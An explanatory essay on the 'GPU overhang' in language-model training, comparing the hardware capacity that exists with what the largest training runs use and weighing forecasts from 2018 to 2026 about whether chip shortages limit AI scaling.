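# The GPU overhang in language-model training: why spare hardware capacity may persist and when plentiful supply would end it

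## What a GPU overhang is

A GPU overhang is the computing hardware that exists, or that someone could quickly buy or build, beyond what the largest AI training runs use. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which developers train and run most of today's AI models. The overhang matters for forecasts of AI progress because developers have made models more capable partly by using more computation to train them. A chip shortage may not slow the growth in training computation for long if there is a lot of spare hardware, but if there is little, the pace of chip production limits that growth.

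Leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that tracks AI hardware. A GPU overhang can exist even during this shortage. Understanding how requires some background on what the chips do and who holds them.

### Chips, training and inference

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and running it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online engineering guide, explains that every matrix multiplication breaks down into multiplications and additions of individual numbers. Each of these steps is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

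An accelerator is a chip that performs many of these operations in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs are the most common kind. They descend from chips for video-game graphics, which needs similar arithmetic. On a typical training job, a GPU can do about ten times as much work as an ordinary processor, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*. Google's own accelerator, the TPU, is less flexible but faster at this one task, and it cannot run a word processor, for example. *How to Think About TPUs* describes it as little more than a core for multiplying matrices attached to a stack of fast memory. Nvidia's chips also have this memory, called high-bandwidth memory or HBM, beside the processor.

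Developers use accelerators for training and inference. In training, they feed a model examples and repeatedly adjust its parameters to improve its predictions. A training run is the continuous computation that produces one model, and a large one can occupy tens of thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. The final run produces the model that the developer releases, and it follows smaller experiments and abandoned attempts. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A single inference step takes almost no computation compared with a training run, but the steps add up. *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models* cites a 2018 OpenAI report, according to which inference already took most of the computation in deep learning.

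A FLOP count measures an amount of work, and FLOP per second measures speed. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run publicly known by mid-2026, which produced xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022, is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, one H100 would take about 16,000 years to complete the run, and 100,000 of them would take about two months. In practice they would take longer, because chips are idle part of the time while data reaches them.

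Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a peak about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit does not account for memory or the speed of the links between chips, so two fleets with the same total can differ a good deal in what they could train.

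### Who designs, makes, owns and rents the chips

Making an accelerator takes three steps: design, fabrication and packaging. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design accelerators, and at the end of 2025 Nvidia's made up about two thirds of the AI computing capacity in use. All but Huawei rely on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make nearly all their accelerators. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the policy think tank IAPS, explains that the factory builds up circuits layer by layer on wafers, which are discs of silicon usually 30 centimetres across, and machines then cut the wafers into single chips. Packaging joins the processor to its stacks of HBM, which come mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The industry calls this step advanced packaging, and TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest part of this process, which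 Epoch AI judged was perhaps memory in late 2025.

A few hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres, own most accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025. Many developers of the most capable models, often called frontier labs, rent computing capacity. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

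A company that owns chips therefore may not use them all for training, even if it has its own AI lab. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* sorts the hyperscalers' use of their chips into three broad categories: renting them to outside customers, supplying their own AI labs, and powering products such as the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI could not determine which use is largest. The chips that Google rents to Anthropic or assigns to search are not available to Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab.

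### Several meanings of "overhang"

Writers on AI have used "hardware overhang" and "compute overhang" to mean at least four different things. Most of the confusion comes from mixing up claims about running models with claims about training them.

In an early sense of the term, an overhang exists when new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. *Computing Overhang*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, defines it this way. The entry's references include a 2012 book chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. People worried about a sudden jump. If someone found a way to run human-level AI on a small fraction of the available hardware, copies of it could spread across the rest.

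*Hardware overhang* (2018), a page by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, defines an overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. The first such system would then soon be followed by many more. If instead the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, the first powerful systems would stay rare.

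The essayist Gwern Branwen gave a reason to expect the first of those two outcomes. A neural network costs vastly more to create than to run, so whoever has the hardware to train a powerful one already has the hardware to run a great many copies. *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, 2020) roughly estimates that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost about $5 million to train and could then write some 500 pages for a dollar. At that rate, training it cost as much as generating 2.5 billion pages. But the total cost of running a model also depends on how much it is used. A model with hundreds of millions of users, or one that works for hours on a single request, can keep a very large fleet of GPUs busy.

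By 2023 "overhang" had so many meanings that Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, advised people to avoid the word or define it each time they used it. When he asked friends what it meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this concept was useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the statement means nothing until one specifies the methods. He suggested, as a standard definition, that an overhang exists to the extent that "the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up".

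The GPU overhang is the hardware side of Stein-Perlman's proposal. From here on, the term means the gap between the accelerator capacity that exists, or that someone could quickly have, and the capacity in use for the largest training runs. This definition fits the question of whether a chip shortage can hold training back. The AI Impacts definition and Gwern's point both concern what happens once a powerful model exists, not whether anyone can get the chips to train it. For example, an accelerator running copies of a finished model is already serving the purpose AI Impacts had in mind, but here it counts as part of the overhang because the next training run might use it.

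Stein-Perlman's version is also more demanding than the GPU overhang. To scale up a run quickly, a developer needs chips, money, data, electricity and engineers who can keep a larger cluster working. Even with a large GPU overhang, runs cannot grow if one of the others is missing. A further caution, from the discussion under his post, is that forecasts should rest on how much hardware a lab could use if it wanted to, rather than on the global supply. This seems right, because a count of the world's accelerators gives an upper bound on the overhang, and the part within reach of any one developer is smaller.

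There is no agreed definition of "quickly" either, but about a year is a sensible reading. Installing delivered chips in a data centre takes weeks or months, while designing a leading accelerator takes a year or longer. A one-year limit therefore includes purchases, transfers between users and extra production of existing designs, but excludes most chips that nobody has yet designed.

### The four parts of the overhang

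Capacity outside the largest training runs comes in four forms:

- Idle chips, which someone has bought and nobody is running. Example: accelerators in a warehouse while their owner waits for a grid connection.
- Chips in other use. Example: the accelerators with which Meta selects advertisements.
- The price-cost gap, the difference between what an accelerator sells for and what it costs to make. Example: a lab whose budget would buy several times as many chips at cost.
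- Factory capacity that could switch to accelerators. Example: a TSMC production line that now makes smartphone processors.

Some chips are always idle, because they take time to get from the factory to a working data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) assumes a lag of one quarter, which implies that about 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents ever sold were not yet running at the end of 2025. Most of that gap is a normal delay that would exist in any growing industry. Chips can also be spare because their owner has too little work for them, but in a tight market this does not last long. For example, xAI could not make use of Colossus 1, one of its two giant data centres, and was handing it to Anthropic in May 2026, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a newsletter essay by Steve Newman.

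Chips in other use include many older ones. Epoch AI found that half of the leading designs since 2017 dropped out of frontier training within about 3.9 years of release. These chips are often still used for inference, but developers probably would not want them back for a large training run, so the raw count of chips in other use overstates this part of the overhang.

Unlike the other three parts of the overhang, the price-cost gap is an amount of money. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 and costs $7,500 to make. A lab with $3 billion could buy 100,000 chips at the market price or 400,000 at cost. But if factories are already producing all they can, a lower price doesn't add any chips and only changes who gets them. The gap turns into computing capacity when supply can expand, or when one buyer gets the low price while others still pay the high one.

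Part of the gap may be scarcity rent, the portion of a price that exists because supply cannot expand to meet demand. Someone other than the chip's seller may collect it. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported that in 2026 the price of a one-year H100 rental contract was 40% above its October 2025 low, while Nvidia and TSMC had hardly reacted to the boom. Much of the gain from scarcity was going to companies that already had chips to rent out, so looking only at Nvidia's margins would miss it.

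Second Thoughts uses "overhang" to mean factory capacity that can be switched to making AI chips. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games, and chip factories could switch to new designs fairly easily. This reserve helps explain how AI computing capacity could grow about a thousandfold from the beginning of 2022 to the spring of 2026, by the essay's figures. Once AI accelerators take up most of the advanced production lines and most of the memory, little capacity is left to convert, and further growth has to wait for new factories.

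### Two borderline cases

An accelerator that is busy answering users' questions is part of the overhang, because its owner could assign it to training instead. The owner would then lose the revenue from those users, and that loss grows as demand for inference rises. An overhang can therefore coexist with a shortage. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the GPU shortage was affecting even Nvidia's own research teams. Those researchers were short of chips because other people were willing to pay for the same chips, and the great majority of those chips were being used for something other than the largest training runs.

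A chip stored in a warehouse without power counts as part of the overhang under the definition, because it exists and no one is using it. However, no training run can use it until someone supplies electricity. An accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much as the chips inside it, so 100,000 chips need about 200 megawatts. Chips left in a warehouse for lack of power are good evidence that their owner isn't limited by the supply of chips, but they don't show that larger training runs are within easy reach, because the owner is short of power instead.

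The four parts would also respond differently to an end of the shortage. Plentiful supply could close the price-cost gap but leave more chips idle. If factories made as many accelerators as anyone wanted to buy, sellers would have to compete and prices would move towards cost. Some buyers, though, would have ordered more chips than they could power or rent out. David Sacks, who serves on the US president's science and technology advisory council, has warned of such a glut, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA’s $500 Billion AI Financing Plan*. He compared it to the "dark fibre" of the dotcom crash, optical cable that telephone companies had laid but that carried no traffic.

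## The argument that chip supply will not hold training back for long

People who believe in a large GPU overhang often conclude that a chip shortage could delay a much larger training run by months but not by years. Different authors have made different parts of the case. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Far more accelerator capacity exists than the largest training runs use.
2. The owners of that capacity can turn it to training.
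3. Accelerator prices contain a margin that competition can cut.
4. Firms other than Nvidia can supply accelerators.
5. Factories can shift production from other chips to accelerators, or expand.

On this argument, money and the willingness to spend it limit the size of a much larger training run, while a chip shortage does so only briefly.

The argument does not need all of these premises, since they describe several ways around a shortage. If plenty of chips exist and their owners can use them for training, a developer can outbid the present users without needing any new chips. If other firms and more factories can make accelerators, new chips will arrive, though later. Lower prices help only if one of these conditions also holds. But all of these routes assume that someone will pay and that a lack of chips is what limits training.

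Whether a shortage would be brief also depends on how fast training runs grow. If a developer has access to ten times the chips that its largest run uses, and its runs grow fivefold a year, it will use up the reserve in about 17 months. A hundredfold reserve would last less than three years. Over a longer period, how fast the reserve refills therefore matters more than how big it is.

### The argument in 2018 and 2020

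OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* already contained much of this reasoning. It found that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. The largest runs at the time used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on computing hardware. Companies could repurpose their inference chips for training, or afford to buy far more chips. Many start-ups were also designing AI chips. OpenAI expected that growth could continue for several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough.

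Andy Jones quantified a similar argument in the summer of 2020, soon after OpenAI published GPT-3. He used "overhang" for a situation in which people have long been able to build transformative AI but have not realised they can. He thought companies could already build a system orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT-3, and he based this on estimates of budgets, the price of computation and the supply of chips.

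Jones started with budgets. GPT-3's computation cost $5 million, and he added perhaps another $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment, which he rounded to $100 billion in total. At GPT-3's price, a run with a hundred times as much computation would cost $500 million. Jones allowed $1 billion or more, which was still only about 1% of the three companies' combined spending. This part of the calculation holds up well as evidence that the companies could afford such a run, but it doesn't show that they wanted to fund one.

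Jones priced computation in petaFLOP/s-days, each being the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days. Nvidia's V100, the data-centre GPU of the time, cost about $10,000 and by his figures managed 30 trillion FLOP per second, so one petaFLOP/s needed 33 of them. Spreading their cost over one year gives about $900 per petaFLOP/s-day, which Jones rounded to $1,000. He then did the same calculation for a gaming card, the RTX 2080 Ti, at $1,000 and 125 trillion FLOP per second. Eight of these cards supply one petaFLOP/s, which lowers the cost to about $22 per petaFLOP/s-day, a figure he gave as $25.

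The 40-fold gap between $1,000 and $25 overstates the margin that competition could cut, because only a factor of ten comes from the price of the card. The other factor of four comes from counting the gaming card's tensor cores, circuits made for multiplying matrices, and leaving out the V100's. A V100 owner could get that improvement by using the chip's tensor cores, without any change in price. Even the factor of ten is not all margin, because gaming cards have less memory and slower links to one another, and a model of GPT-3's size has to be spread over many chips.

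If $25 had been a realistic price, GPT-3 would have cost about $91,000 to train, and a run a hundred times larger about $9 million. Jones suspected that other bottlenecks kept anyone from reaching this price, since otherwise someone would have built GPT-3 much sooner. A more informative figure is the commercial price of Google's TPU v3 from the same period. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calculated that it was about $450 per petaFLOP/s-day if the chip ran at its advertised maximum all the time. They thought that GPT-3 had probably cost about $4.6 million, or nearly $1,300 per petaFLOP/s-day. Jones's upper figure was therefore about right, and nobody is known to have trained a large model at a price near his lower one.

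Jones estimated that training GPT-3 took 500 GPU-years, meaning 500 chips running for a year, by dividing $5 million by $10,000 per V100. He put this at about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales. Calculating from GPT-3's FLOP count gives about 330 GPU-years at the speed he assumed, so his figure is reasonable for a rough estimate.

GPT-3 used a tiny part of the chip supply, but a run a hundred times larger would have needed 50,000 GPU-years, or everything that Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter. Four companies attempting runs of that size would have needed a full year's sales. Jones wrote that such a scale-up by multiple companies "could saturate this supply", and that manufacturers would find it hard to raise production within months. So even in its early form, the argument that chips were plentiful applied to one ambitious buyer but not to several at once.

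He compared the run with new sales and left out the chips that companies already owned. A cloud company could also have used GPUs from its existing data centres, which would have eased the limit if those chips were suitable and the company was willing to take them away from other work.

### What happened to the forecast

Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, on "timelines measured in months". That did not happen, and when a reader asked about it nine months later, Jones replied that his post now seemed "shrill" and that reality had fallen well short of his fears. He still saw a substantial chance that someone would reveal something ten times larger within 18 months, but thought a hundredfold increase in that time was very unlikely.

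He still thought AI projects could run on vastly larger budgets, but wrote that "convincing the people with those budgets" was much harder than he had thought. He had also assumed that other people would react to GPT-3 roughly as he did, but he knew of no one else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it.

Gwern Branwen had given a similar explanation in the discussion under the original post. In his view, OpenAI was betting that larger models would keep getting more capable, and its rivals did not believe this. Of Google's two AI labs, Google Brain was too focused on practical products, and DeepMind expected to have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one. He thought the rivals could have copied OpenAI fairly easily if they had wanted to.

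Other possible explanations are a general chip shortage and the difficulty of connecting thousands of chips. The shortage began soon after Jones's post, and by the end of 2021 GPUs were selling at two or three times their retail price, according to Lohn and Musser. They also called the traffic between processors arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

Still, their figures suggest that hardware was not far out of reach. They estimated that a model with a hundred times GPT-3's parameters would need at least 7,600 GPUs for a year, at a cost of about $200 million. Megatron-Turing NLG, announced in October 2021, had already used 4,480 GPUs. That was more than half the minimum, though training the larger model on that many would have taken more than a year. Unwillingness is therefore a better explanation than a lack of chips, although engineering difficulty may have contributed to that unwillingness.

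### The opposite forecast

Lohn and Musser thought that growth in training computation would soon slow, and might have begun to slow already. They asked how long the trend OpenAI reported in 2018, a doubling every 3.4 months, could continue. If it did continue and the price of computation stayed constant, by June 2026 the largest training run would cost more than annual US GDP. If computation per dollar doubled every two years, this would happen only 11 months later.

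They did the same for chip supply and estimated that by December 2025, a single training run that followed the trend would need every accelerator in every data centre for three years. They noted that if their count of accelerators were off by a factor of ten, this date would move by only a year.

Lohn and Musser's count of GPUs was probably far too high. They estimated that 28 million Nvidia GPUs went into data centres each year, by assuming that data centres' share of Nvidia's revenue was also their share of its chips. At Jones's price of $10,000 each, those chips would have brought in $280 billion a year, many times Nvidia's total revenue at the time. Jones's own figures imply sales of only about 200,000 a year. Lohn and Musser acknowledged that their method overcounted, since data-centre chips cost more than gaming cards, but the difference matters for how much slack there was in 2021.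 They calculated that a still larger model, needing 83,000 GPUs for a year, would use 0.2% of the accelerators entering data centres annually. On Jones's figures, it would have used about 40% of the GPUs Nvidia sold to data centres in a year.

They were right that the old trend could not last. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing more than elevenfold a year, and the largest language-model runs have since grown about half as fast. But this slower growth continued for years after they wrote and took training runs far beyond the hundredfold increase Jones had expected.

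### How much the largest runs have grown

Since 2020 the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Some of the models along the way, with estimates mostly from Epoch AI, are:

| Model | Released | Training computation (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 60 |
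| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | about 130 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 1,600 |

The hundredfold increase therefore came between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, three to four years after Jones's post. It needed far fewer chips than he had supposed. According to Epoch AI, Meta used 16,000 H100s for 72 days, or about 3,200 GPU-years. The run was about 130 times larger than GPT-3's but took only about six times the GPU-years Jones gave for GPT-3, because each H100 did roughly 20 times as much work per day. Better chips can also ease a shortage, which the five premises leave out. Improving chips takes longer than a year or so, but over four years it contributed more than increasing their number.

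Epoch AI also gives a total increase of about 10,000-fold since 2020, far more than the 1,600-fold increase from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The difference is probably due mostly to the starting point, because the larger figure follows a trend among the top five models of each period, and GPT-3 was already far larger than earlier language models. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was a little over fourfold a year.

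Longer runs account for part of the growth in training compute, and they need no extra chips. Epoch AI found that training time has increased about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months, because longer ones would not make economic sense. Most of the growth has come from larger machines. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and the largest now have more than 100,000 chips. Once runs stop getting longer, developers who want the same growth will have to add computing power faster.

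It is less clear how fast the largest runs were growing in 2026. By mid-2026 no one had publicly announced a larger run than Grok 4's, and outside estimates for other developers may be too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. The largest models may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), because the statement covers only most of them. But if a leading lab can advance the frontier with runs of this size, the chips needed for one final run may be a small share of the chips it wants.

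### How much the supply of chips has grown

Steve Newman writes in Second Thoughts that AI computing capacity has risen a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, which looks too high by a factor of about five. His essay also gives a doubling time of seven months for installed capacity. At that rate, capacity would have doubled about seven and a half times between January 2022 and mid-May 2026, growing about 180-fold. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 gives almost the same result.

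The thousandfold figure may come from the way people count chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up sales starting in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers. Dividing the latest total by the first one compares today's stock with a few months of Nvidia's sales, because the first total leaves out all earlier chips.

A rough check supports this. If the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and this was a thousand times the stock at the start of 2022, the earlier stock was only 20,000. Yet Jones's figures imply that Nvidia sold about 200,000 data-centre GPUs in 2020 alone. If these were V100s, each with about an eighth of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, those sales came to 25,000 H100-equivalents.

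Growth of 180-fold in a little over four years is still very fast, and it supports the premise that factories can shift their output. It also roughly matches the growth in computing power behind the largest training runs. Training computation grew fivefold a year, but partly because runs got longer. Without that effect, the computing power behind each run grew about 3.6-fold a year, while the world's supply grew 3.3-fold. The largest runs therefore used more computing power mostly because the world's supply grew, and their share of that supply rose only slowly.

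Growth in chip supply has slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year covered by its *AI chips*. If the largest training runs kept growing at their earlier rate, they would now take a rising share of the world's chips.

### From overhang to shortage

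Besides chip factories, the reserve that Newman described included digital text for training and office work that could be automated. AI companies could expand quickly by drawing on this reserve, but by 2026 demand for computation was growing faster than supply. Second Thoughts attributes this mainly to AI agents, which can work for minutes or hours on a single request. A software engineer running several agents can use more computation in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. AI companies, especially Anthropic, were tightening usage limits or charging by use instead of a flat fee.

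In late 2025 people worried that AI companies had spent too much. By April 2026 several frontier labs feared they had not spent enough on computing capacity, according to *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026). Some had underestimated demand, and others had failed to secure the chips, energy or data-centre leases they needed.

This shortage differs from 2020 because funding is now available. It is also harder to relieve by switching factories from other products. Newman cited a forecast that AI would take most of the world's memory-chip production in 2026 and 69% in 2027. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI already accounts for just under 60% of the 2026 output of N3, TSMC's family of 3-nanometre manufacturing processes.

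Newman expected the effect of the reserve to fade over the next few years and demand for chips to exceed supply for at least that long. If he is right, a chip shortage may no longer be brief. He still expected progress to continue, because manufacturers are building new factories and better algorithms get more out of each chip.

### Which premises the 2020 episode tested

Events after Jones's post are good evidence that far more capacity existed than the largest run used. Training GPT-3 had taken about 1% of what one company sold in a quarter. The events also support the part of the conclusion about willingness, since the companies that could afford a much larger run did not attempt one for years.

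The other four premises were never tested, because nobody tried to buy or reassign chips on the scale that Jones had in mind. No cloud company found out how many of its chips it could combine for one training run, or what its customers would do if it took their chips away. No buyer placed an order large enough to test whether Nvidia would cut its prices, whether a rival could supply the chips instead, or how quickly factories would increase output. Factories did increase output after 2022, but they had a lot of other production that they could convert.

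Jones's forecast failed when chips were available and few people wanted to spend a billion dollars on a model. In 2026 many buyers are willing to spend far more, and they are competing for the same chips. Jones expected supply to run short under these conditions.

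## How much accelerator capacity lies outside the largest training runs

By the main estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the running capacity for all its work, and a single training run as large as Grok 4's would take around 1%. The argument is therefore right in its first premise, that far more capacity exists than the largest runs use. But most of the other chips are busy, and a developer who wants them has to pay at least what they earn now.

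### The leading labs' share of the world's chips

No one publishes a count of the world's accelerators, so Epoch AI estimates the number from sales. For Nvidia, it divides the company's revenue from AI chips by estimates of their average price. As a rough check, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million and about 2.5 million. A Blackwell chip has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so Epoch AI's total is lower than Huang's by a little under a million H100-equivalents, or less than 5% of the world total.

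The number of chips that were running is harder to estimate. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale well before a cloud company receives the chips, for example when a server manufacturer buys them first. If the lag from sale to use was two quarters instead of one, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. OpenAI's fleet of about 1.7 million would then have been 14% of the total instead of 11%.

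OpenAI's chip count can be estimated from the power capacity of its data centres, which the company put at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures into chips by assuming that each year's new capacity held the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling at the time, and dividing the power by what each model and its server draw. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A second calculation divides the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by the hourly price of a GPU, and gives 1.64 million. The two calculations have mostly different inputs, so their agreement is good evidence that the true number is close. The main risk is that OpenAI's gigawatts included cooling and other building loads, which would reduce the power-based estimate to just over a million.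 Epoch AI gives this a 10% chance.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates for five labs at the end of 2025, covering research, training and inference. The last column compares each estimate with 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

| Lab | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of running capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
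| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the running capacity. If only 12 million were running, the share would be about half, so Epoch AI's conclusion that the five labs together probably used less than half depends on the shorter lag. A longer lag would also slightly lower the estimate for OpenAI, because fewer of its chips would have been Blackwells, so a share far above half is unlikely.

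The evidence for the other labs is weaker. Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an interest in how that comparison looked. Some independent evidence supports the figure. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rented many other chips from Amazon and Google.

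Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's capacity, but it is hard to tell how much of it their AI labs had. Google says that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, but this half includes some use of its Gemini models by business customers. The other half serves DeepMind and products such as search. Outside analysts thought that in mid-2025 Meta split its chips about equally between frontier AI and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Meta then gave frontier AI a much higher priority.

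The table leaves out some frontier AI work. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which may take up to a quarter as much capacity as OpenAI's own fleet. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI labs, whose size Epoch AI could not estimate. These omissions make the labs' share of inference look too small, but they matter less for training. OpenAI doesn't control Microsoft's chips, so it probably can't move them from serving customers to a training run.

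This leaves about 10 million H100-equivalents running outside the five labs. Epoch AI does not fully break down their use, but it names smaller language-model developers, companies that run openly available models, and work on images, video, biology and recommendations. Many of these users rent from the same cloud companies as OpenAI and Anthropic, so a lab could in principle outbid them when their contracts end. OpenAI and Anthropic are already increasing their share.

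### From a lab's chips to its final runs

Most of a leading lab's chips are not used for its largest training run either. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing capacity about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. Anthropic put more into R&D. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most going to R&D and less than a third to serving customers.

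Final runs are only a part of R&D, which also includes smaller experiments, abandoned models and the generation of artificial training data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much went to the final runs of released models at three companies:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
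| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the companies' final training runs from the FLOP used to train each model released up to a quarter after the spending period. They divided the FLOP by the chips' estimated actual speed to get GPU-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They assumed that chips ran at 15% to 35% of peak speed for the main part of training.

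The range of possible error is wide. About 40% of MiniMax's total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to that of the other two companies. That figure is probably too low, because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts its experiments in the total. Under any of these assumptions, final runs are still a minority of R&D spending at all three companies.

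These percentages are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP, because engineers work hard to keep every chip busy during them, while experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Spending is the more useful measure of the overhang's size because it reflects how many chips a task occupies and for how long, including the time they sit idle between experiments and no one else can use them.

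The other 80% to 90% is useful too. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need computing capacity to find out which of their ideas work. Some of the demand for this capacity now comes from AI systems that do research. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven R&D used about 12% of its R&D computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

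A lab can, however, choose a different balance. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier could learn from the leaders what works, skip many experiments and put more of its chips into final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle it. If they are right, a leading lab that was confident in its methods could also enlarge its final run without renting more chips.

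An estimate for OpenAI has to combine figures from different years. Half of its fleet at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100-equivalents. If final runs still took about a tenth of that half, they occupied some 87,000 on average, or 0.5% of the capacity running worldwide. Labs don't spread their final runs evenly over the year, but even if OpenAI did all of them in the same 100 days, they would have needed about 320,000 H100-equivalents during that time, or 2% of the world's running capacity.

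### How many chips one run needs

The same question can be approached from the size of a model's training run. The number of FLOP that a group of chips performs is:

number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. At 35% utilisation, a million H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). This is six times the estimate for Grok 4. A 10²⁶ FLOP run of the same length would need only about 33,000 H100-equivalents.

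| Training run | FLOP | H100-equivalents needed for 100 days | Share of the 16 million running at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6,600 | 0.04% |
| A run at 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 33,000 | 0.2% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 165,000 | 1% |
| A run on OpenAI's whole 2025 fleet | 5.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.74 million | 11% |

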